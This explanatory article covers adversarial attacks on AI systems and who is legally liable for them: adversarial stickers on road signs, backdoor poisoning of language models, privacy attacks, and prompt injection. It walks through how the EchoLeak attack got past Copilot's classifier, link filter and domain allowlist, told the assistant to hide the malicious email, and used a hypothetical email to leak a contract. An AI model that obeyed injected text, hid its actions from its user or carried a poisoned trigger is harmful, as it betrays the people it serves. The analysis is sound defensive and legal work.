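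Twenty-eight of the 30 set-ups failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring the same attacks between academic models. The laboratory figures also did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% never worked, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% hid a stop sign from one of the cars on all three runs.

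Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after seeing it for one second and kept it there for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If the sticker had a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it would hide the sign on only 35% of approaches. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective, since the car has to recognise it only once. With a 10% chance of recognition at each of the ten moments, a fake sign would succeed on 65% of approaches.

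Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The tests took place on a parking roof, in sunshine and at 5 mph, using attacks first published between 2018 and 2022. Newer attacks might work better, and attacks might be harder in ordinary traffic. The 6.67% figure is an average over set-ups, but an attacker wouldn't choose a set-up at random. They can rent the vulnerable model and try a few stickers in a car park to find the one that works every time.

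Attacks on the software that steers a car have produced stronger results, though not on commercial vehicles. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers used a phone screen to show changing patterns to a physical test vehicle instructed to drive straight. The vehicle followed the whole sequence of left, right and straight in both places where they tried this. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on recorded driving scenes. For one recent driving model, the patches raised the rate of situations with dangerously little time to avoid a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such numbers. It cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, because the tracking and planning software compensated.

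### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in the training data before the model is trained, and the developer's own training procedure then builds the fault into the model. The most troublesome version is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, an attacker might teach the CV-ranking company's program to reward an odd phrase by slipping a few dozen files that contain it, all with top scores, into the training data. An ordinary test set would not reveal the backdoor because it would not contain the phrase.

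Developers train large language models on text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per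 parameter, the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates a successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Larger models apparently learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

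The pattern also held for other kinds of backdoor. In one experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

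This is strong evidence that the share of poisoned data is the wrong thing to measure, at least for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and not very useful to most attackers. Developers also train their models further before release, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive that. In their language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters, although earlier work they cite estimated that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text collected for training.

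A company can also acquire a backdoor inside a component it gets from someone else, which is called model poisoning. If the ranking company downloads a pre-trained language model and adapts it to CVs, whoever made or altered that model could have planted a trigger. The company would have no training data to inspect and would have to search for an unknown phrase among all possible inputs. Buying from a supplier it trusts and checking that nobody altered the files in transit are probably more effective than any test it could run later.

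### Extracting data and copying models

Confidentiality attacks reveal something the provider wanted to keep private, without changing the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as someone's CV, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to be a little more confident on examples they were trained on, so if the program is unusually confident about this CV, it was probably one of the fifty thousand in the training data. An employer could use this to learn that one of its staff had applied for a job elsewhere. If a model was trained on the patients of an addiction clinic, finding out that someone's record was in the training data is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

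A failed attack proves little here, as Cresswell points out, since a better one might succeed. The main defence with a guarantee is differential privacy. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε limits leakage and is unrelated to the ε that measures distance for adversarial examples. If δ is zero and ε is 1, an attacker who starts with even odds that a person's record was in the data can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee provides hardly any protection. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the parameters at each training step and then adding noise. This tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, whose unusual examples would otherwise have changed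 the parameters most.

Protecting the privacy of training data can also conflict with defences against other attacks. Cresswell cites a test of six defences against adversarial examples in which all six made membership inference easier, because hardening a model can increase the influence of individual training examples. Conversely, models trained with differential privacy tend to be easier to fool. A provider that fixes one weakness should therefore repeat its tests for the other.

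In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. If the scoring model were a weighted sum of 20 features, 21 well-chosen inputs would reveal every weight exactly. Copying a neural network takes far more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate. It can still save a competitor much of the cost of development, and an attacker can use it to design adversarial examples in private, then try the best ones on the original. Providers can limit the number of queries and return a rank or a rounded score, which slows the attacker but also gives honest customers less information.

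Nolte and colleagues include attacks that reconstruct training data in the wider field of adversarial robustness. When those data describe people, they come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as cybersecurity law. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, so a company can be in breach if outsiders can recover names or work histories from its model, even if nobody broke into its servers. It may then have to notify the data protection authority and sometimes the people concerned. After an ordinary leak, the company can fix the vulnerability and delete the exposed files. Repairing a model is harder, because deleting a CV from the company's records doesn't remove its influence on the model's parameters. The most reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the CV.

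## Attacks through instructions: prompt injection and jailbreaks

An attacker may need to write only a sentence to attack a language model, whereas altering pixels or planting documents in training data takes some technical skill. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them against its intended use. The hidden instruction for ChatGPT to praise an engineering candidate was an example. In a jailbreak, the instructions come from the model's own user, who wants an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

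### Orders and documents in one stream of text

A company that builds an assistant on a language model writes standing instructions for it, such as "summarise the user's email politely". The user types a request, and the software fetches the relevant emails. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

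The software usually inserts markers that show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model distinguishes the parts only because developers trained it on examples where the correct response followed the company's and the user's instructions and ignored commands inside documents. That training makes the model less likely to obey commands in a document, but doesn't rule it out. Payroll software, by contrast, keeps data separate from instructions. It stores an employee's name in a field that it never executes, so changing the name to "Double my salary" has no effect on the employee's pay.

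Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not help, because the user may well want the assistant to deal with some of them, such as an emailed request for travel dates by Friday. The model has to work out from the text alone which instructions the user would want carried out, and the attacker writes part of that text.

### From an email to a leak

Suppose an assistant can read its user's inbox, search the company's files and send messages. An attacker sends the user a routine email about a conference invoice. In one paragraph, the attacker asks whoever processes the message to find the latest supplier contract and forward it to an outside address.

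The next morning the user asks for a summary of unread mail, and the software puts the text of each email into the prompt. The attacker's paragraph makes a file search command a likely continuation, so the model produces one. The software runs the search and adds the contract to the prompt. The model then produces a command to send the contract. The software confirms that the user's account may send email, then sends the contract. The model writes the summary, perhaps without mentioning the contract. The attacker has stolen no password, and the assistant had permission for every step.

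Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September, gives a similar example. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and threaten every assistant that summarises it.

The harm depends mostly on what the assistant can access. If it can only read one email and summarise it, the attacker can make the summary misleading. If it can also read private files and send information out, the attacker can steal data. If it has access to a bank account or a company's servers, the attack can lose money or delete records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to estimate the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools.

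Blocking only the obviously dangerous actions does not stop attacks made up of routine steps. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite earlier work on such attacks. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all normal administrative tasks, but together they amount to ransomware.

### EchoLeak

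Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a real case of prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the emails and files its user has access to. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which started with a single email. It took effect when the victim asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with internal documents. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

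The attack had to get past several protections. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, so the researchers phrased the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. Because Copilot couldn't send email by itself, they had it put a link in its answer, with the confidential information in the web address. A filter removed links in the usual format but missed a variant that lists the address separately at the end of the text.

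The victim would still have had to click a link. The researchers replaced the link with an image, which the application loads automatically, and the request for the image carried the secret. The application accepted images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the request went through Teams to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

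Aim privately reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. A widely used product was therefore vulnerable for months, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

Much of the chain consisted of ordinary bugs. Programmers can correct a link filter or remove a careless entry from a list of approved domains, which closes this route but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. The case also shows how hard it is to know what an assistant can do. Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, but an attacker could use its ability to display an image to do the same thing.

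### Outsiders, users and planted text

In EchoLeak, an outsider attacks a user who has done nothing wrong and may never find out. The attacker usually can't see the assistant's answers but can buy the same product and practise on it first.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards, and the likely victims are other people, such as the targets of malware the model helps write. Early jailbreaks asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who had no restrictions. The user sees every answer and can rephrase the request until something works, but the provider can also see the conversation and close the account. OpenAI trains its model to refuse, runs classifiers alongside it, and later analyses usage to find people who got through. These protections also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic, for example, chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and accepts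 that they block some harmless requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained for the purpose. In a direct attack, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, which is close to a jailbreak but somewhat broader. A success rate of one in 2,000 would deter someone typing attacks by hand more than someone automating them. Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks that hid instructions in emails, web pages and other content, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

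A model can improve against prompt injection without improving against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

A third party can also plant text for any system that happens to read it, such as a comment in a software repository or a hidden line on a web page. Kurakin and colleagues mention that some researchers have put instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to write a favourable report. The attacker does not need to know who will read the text or which model that reader uses. The CV template with hidden text works this way too.

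These differences affect who can prevent the harm and may affect who is responsible for it. The AI Act's cybersecurity rule refers to "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits the sender of a malicious email more easily than a paying customer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that malicious misuse of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, gets relatively little attention in the Act. Providers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to doing much more about misuse.

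### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan runs a large public competition with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in this competition. Participants wrote text such as an email or a code comment to try to make the model take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios they also had to keep the model's final answer from revealing what had happened, since this is often all a user reads.

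Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at these rates, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so a determined attacker might do best to develop attacks against the most robust model first.

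The participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges.

The models in that study are now old. Gray Swan held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan turns successful attacks into a benchmark for newer models, and Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had AI agents invent new attacks for each target. Sixteen agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

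| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepMind agents | 150 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepMind agents | 320 | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepMind agents | 150 | 13% |
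| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepMind agents | 320 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | DeepMind agents | 320 | 99% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash's results in the two tests differ by a factor of ten, partly because the DeepMind attackers had far more attempts and could adapt to this model, while the benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote against other models. The goals also differed. DeepMind's attackers only had to trigger a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a request to book a tutor, so having learned to avoid harmful actions does not help a model here. DeepMind also switched off the separate defences that protect Gemini in Google's products, so 34% is not the rate at which a customer's assistant would fail.

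Stronger attackers succeeded far more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but Argon broke a copy of itself in 13% of scenarios. Attackers also improved with practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon started with no strategies and couldn't save any, but in only 5% when Argon could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios.

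Fable 5.1's 1.0% is a strong result, but it combines very different situations. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding cases and none where it used other tools. Classifiers also diverted about 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, although this made little difference to the success rate. Benchmarks also change over time. Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts in the version that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported when the model was released, and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

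Comparing companies is even harder because they disclose different amounts. When VentureBeat looked at their safety documents in mid-2026, Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of environment, OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI and Google have both published more since then.

An attack can also do damage without taking control of the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October that mostly covers older and smaller models, found that attackers took over 19.6% of runs on average. They took over only 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an injection was present. Successful attacks can explain only part of that fall, and the model almost never refused a task, so the extra text seems to have distracted it.

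### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in documents. Within 150 attempts, DeepMind's agents successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. Training against injections probably explains some of the improvement, though the newer model is also more capable in general. Specialised training is not always enough. Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, belonged to a group of open models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust.

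The system around the model can also mark outside text more clearly, for example by wrapping it in tags. David C cites work at Microsoft showing that this makes injections harder. Tagging adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the model respects the tags.

Filters inspect the text before the model acts on it. A filter that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" is easy to build, but attackers can easily avoid it by rewording the request. Better filters use a trained classifier, and their measured effect varies widely. In one browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filter, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the figures are shares of all attacks the model encountered.

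The benefit can look smaller to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, when it controlled a computer through its screen:

| Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| 200 | On | 57.1% |

If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. The same attack on the same model failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. A provider therefore learns more from testing its own product than from a model's average attack success rate.

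Filters also produce false alarms. An assistant may discard a computer security newsletter its user wants to read because the newsletter quotes an injection in full. Anthropic combines a filter on incoming text with a second classifier that can block dangerous actions, and argues that an attacker would have to defeat both independently. Using both is better than relying on one, but multiplying their failure rates would probably understate the risk, as it does for back-up models that fail on the same rare cases. An attacker can look for a message that gets through the filter and leads to an action the second classifier doesn't block.

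### Fewer permissions and human approval

An assistant that cannot access the payroll files cannot leak them, however persuasive the email is. Ordinary access controls provide this protection, so repeated attempts don't weaken it. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

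The rule makes assistants much less convenient. People buy an assistant like Copilot so that it can answer a customer's email with information from internal files, which is the combination the rule forbids. A company could keep most of the benefit by letting the assistant draft the reply and having the user send it. It would also have to find and close side channels like the image in EchoLeak.

Asking the user to approve each risky action works best when such actions are rare and easy to understand, such as a payment of €4,000 to an unknown account. If a programming assistant asked for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 were malicious, the user would see a malicious request about once every 250 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Tests of the model alone can't measure how many people would notice it. Most products also keep a record of the assistant's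 actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively afterwards.

Approval also takes time, which makes an assistant that is supposed to work alone less useful. A sensible compromise is to ask for approval only before actions that are irreversible or send data outside the company. The approval request should show the recipient and contents from the actual command, because the model's description of it may be part of the attack.

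### Whether design can contain the problem

Web developers faced what looks like the same problem in the 1990s. Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A site would insert a visitor's search text directly into a command, so an attacker could type a fragment of SQL and the database would execute it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then never treats that text as a command.

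David C argues that the history of SQL injection misleads security professionals about prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, and it has no separate channel for text it must not obey. Developers use training, tags and filters to try to add this distinction afterwards. David C therefore expects that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully removed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted something similar in December 2025.

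The article instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix this problem, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, watch for failed tool commands that may show an attacker practising, and treat what is left as a residual risk. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

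One reply is that models will become good enough for the theoretical weakness not to matter. The evidence for this has improved. Opus 5 resisted every attack in a test with 129 browser scenarios, and recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. But Kurakin and colleagues began with similar results, and their stronger attackers still succeeded. Models that are better at resisting attacks also tend to be better at inventing them, so progress in general ability helps attackers as well as defenders.

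A more convincing approach is to assume that the model can be fooled and try to make this harmless. Suppose a user asks an assistant to put the meeting from Anna's latest email in the calendar. A planning model receives only this request and writes out the steps: find the email, extract the date and time, create the entry. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date and a time. Ordinary code checks their format and creates the entry. Even if Anna's email is full of malicious commands, the worst it can do is put the wrong meeting in the calendar. CaMeL and FIDES, which Kurakin and colleagues list among the defences, work broadly this way. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that isolate untrusted text, because the same attack templates worked on so many models.

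This comes close to a parameterised query, because the email's contents fill a blank in a plan that somebody else wrote. The protection holds for any wording of the attack, provided the ordinary code is correct. David C also recommends safeguards of this kind, so the remaining disagreement is about how many useful tasks fit the design. "Add Anna's meeting" fits, but "Deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox" doesn't, because the assistant can't choose its actions until it has read the emails. A developer can allow a short list of actions for requests like the second, but an attacker may then be able to choose from that list.

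Isolation also doesn't help much when the harm lies in the answer itself. The CV-ranking program needs no access to email or files, so an employer can lock it down completely. But the program still has to read the CV to score it, and the applicant's hidden paragraph only has to raise that score.

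## Why the law holds providers responsible for attacks by others

When a job applicant hides a paragraph in a CV to trick a ranking program, most of the legal duty to prevent the trick falls on the company that sold the program. This is so even though the applicant knows that it is a trick and the company may have done a competent job. Courts reached a similar result long ago for landlords and employers whose tenants or staff became victims of crime.

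### From the attacker's wrong to the provider's duty

The usual argument begins with the claim that providers can foresee attacks. A provider often knows roughly how people will attack its system, even though it can't know who they will be. Job applicants learn from online videos to hide white text in their résumés, and researchers publish working prompt injections. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a consultant, predicts that American jurors will treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and therefore as a sign of inadequate safeguards. No verdicts yet confirm this prediction.

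Foreseeability alone can't be enough to make a provider responsible for an attack. Makers of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings, but courts don't hold them liable. The argument for holding providers responsible is stronger for prompt injection, where the product fails its own user, for example by forwarding the user's contracts to a stranger. In a jailbreak, as in a stabbing, the user gets what they want from the product and someone else suffers.

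The provider can also often prevent the attack more cheaply than anyone else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. If 500 employers use the ranking program, one engineer at the provider can make the extractor drop invisible text for all of them. Otherwise, recruiters at each company have to turn the text of every CV black to reveal it.

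Other attacks are easier for someone other than the provider to prevent. An employer can deny an email assistant access to payroll files, and the laboratory that trained the model has the most influence over how readily it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Gardhouse and colleagues call this spread of responsibility the "many hands problem". They argue that AI agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the laboratory, the company that builds the system and the company that uses it. This is a reason to give each of them a duty rather than put everything on the provider.

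Victims usually can't inspect the product. A cyclist, for example, can't test the software of an approaching car. A bank that buys an AI assistant, however, can commission its own tests and negotiate a warranty, so this part of the argument supports stronger protection for individuals than for companies. Providers can't fully inspect a learned model either, which makes it harder to blame them for a particular weakness, but they can still insure against the losses and spread the cost over all their customers.

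Finally, the attacker often can't be found, for example when someone sends malicious email from a throwaway account. A job applicant who puts an attack in a résumé can be identified from the name and phone number on it, but even a known attacker may have no money to pay for a serious injury. Victims therefore need another source of compensation, but this argument relies on the earlier ones to show why the provider should be that source.

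### A crime in the middle of the chain

American courts can hold a defendant liable for someone else's deliberate crime when that crime is the very risk the defendant should have guarded against. Providers can object that the crime breaks the chain of causation between their product and the harm, but judges accept this argument less readily than they once did. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier attacks in the building and had let its security decline.

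The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied similar reasoning to computers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen data on 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of data it had collected and stored on an internet-connected computer, and that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty.

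English law is more cautious about holding people liable for harm done by others. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), youths broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords found the cinema's owner not liable, partly because it did not know about earlier break-ins and small fires there. An AI provider would have trouble arguing that it did not know about a well-known attack, such as white text in CVs, which newspapers have reported. It would have a better chance with a new attack.

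A more serious objection is that no provider can prevent every attack. Negligence law answers this by requiring only reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the expected loss it would avoid:

B < P × L

where P is the probability of the harm and L its size.

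Suppose a provider's assistant suffers 40 successful attacks a year, each costing the victim €10,000. A filter that costs €200,000 a year would stop 30 of them and save victims €300,000, so a careful provider would install it. A second filter at the same price would stop five of the remaining ten attacks and save only €50,000, so reasonable care doesn't require it. If attackers became five times as active, the second filter would save €250,000, and the provider would have to install it even though its product hadn't changed.

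Under negligence law, the victims of the ten attacks that the first filter misses get nothing from the provider. Other victims may also get nothing, because they have to show what a careful provider would have done, usually without access to the defendant's test results. Courts in many countries also refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. The Pennsylvania court allowed the employees' claim despite such a rule, but courts elsewhere may not allow similar claims.

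### Software as a product

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under EU rules dating from 1985, a manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of damage that a defective product causes, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

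Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. For example, if a medical-device maker downloads a free model with a hidden backdoor and the backdoor makes the device unsafe, an injured patient can claim compensation from the device maker.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. But an older car could come under the new rules if a later software update substantially modifies it, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

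Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on a small-business site. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law for a while.

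### What makes a vulnerable product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and according to a recital, a vulnerability can make a product defective. Warnings do not make an otherwise unsafe product safe. A provider of a driving system therefore cannot avoid liability by warning about doctored road signs in the manual.

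If the product is defective, an attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Article 13 applies this rule to any act of a third party, and the accompanying recital gives the example of someone "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". The manufacturer may still try to recover what it paid from the attacker under national law. The rule answers the objection that an attack breaks the chain of causation, but only once the victim has established a defect. A successful attack does not prove a defect, just as a good lock that burglars break with explosives may still be as safe as anyone could expect.

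Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it comes from software within their control or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, so a manufacturer may stop supporting an old product, but it risks liability if an unpatched vulnerability then leads to an injury. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an available update. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

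Most victims have difficulty proving their claim. The European Parliament and Council kept the rule that the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but made this easier in several ways. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply with the order, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary circumstances. A missing log can count as a breach of such a requirement if the law requires the product to keep one.

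Another presumption seems designed for cases about learned models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the victim needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

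The manufacturer also has a defence if even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, though countries may exclude this defence for particular types of product. The defence could often succeed if courts define the defect as a weakness to one particular pattern, because hardly anyone can discover in advance the exact pattern that will fool a model next year. It will rarely succeed if they define the defect as the general weakness to small changes in images, which researchers have known about for over a decade. The broader definition fits the directive better, because a person's safety depends on what the car does at the junction, not on which pattern caused it.

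### A doctored stop sign

Suppose a vandal puts a printed sticker on a stop sign in 2028. A car that is driving itself doesn't recognise the sign, enters the junction and breaks a cyclist's leg. Nobody identifies the vandal. The cyclist would probably claim first from the car's insurer, which could then take over the claim against the manufacturer. The directive protects any natural person injured by a defect in the car, so it doesn't matter that the cyclist never bought it.

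The cyclist's lawyer would argue that people expect a car to stop at a sign that human drivers can still read. The manufacturer would reply that no system resists every sticker. A comparison with other cars could matter, since stickers hid stop signs from only one of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the lawyer would also want the manufacturer's test records. The records might show that engineers knew about the weakness and sent out no update, or that they never tested for stickers.

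The cyclist's lawyer might also rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. The manufacturer could object that a doctored sign is not an ordinary circumstance, and that one recital defines reasonably foreseeable use partly through "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which doesn't describe vandalism. The cyclist's better answer is that the owner was using the car normally and the vandal wasn't using it at all. It isn't clear which side a court would take. The presumption for technically complex cases is probably safer for the cyclist, since it doesn't depend on this point.

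If the claim succeeds, the cyclist recovers medical costs, lost income, the price of a privately used bicycle and, as far as national law allows, compensation for pain. The vandal's share of the blame does not change the amount. But if the sticker covered so much of the sign that a careful human would have missed it too, the car is probably not defective, and the cyclist would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

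### An assistant that pays a thief

Suppose someone asks an assistant to pay the bills in their inbox. A hidden instruction in one email replaces the builder's account number with the attacker's, and the assistant transfers €8,000. The assistant may be as defective as the car, but nobody is hurt, no property is damaged and no data are lost. The customer has suffered "pure economic loss", which the directive does not compensate.

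Small changes to the attack change the result:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The cyclist's medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| A bicycle used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| A delivery bicycle used only for work | No |
| Repairs to the defective car itself | No |
| Family photos deleted by the assistant | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| A company's accounts deleted by the assistant | No |
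| €8,000 transferred to a thief | No |
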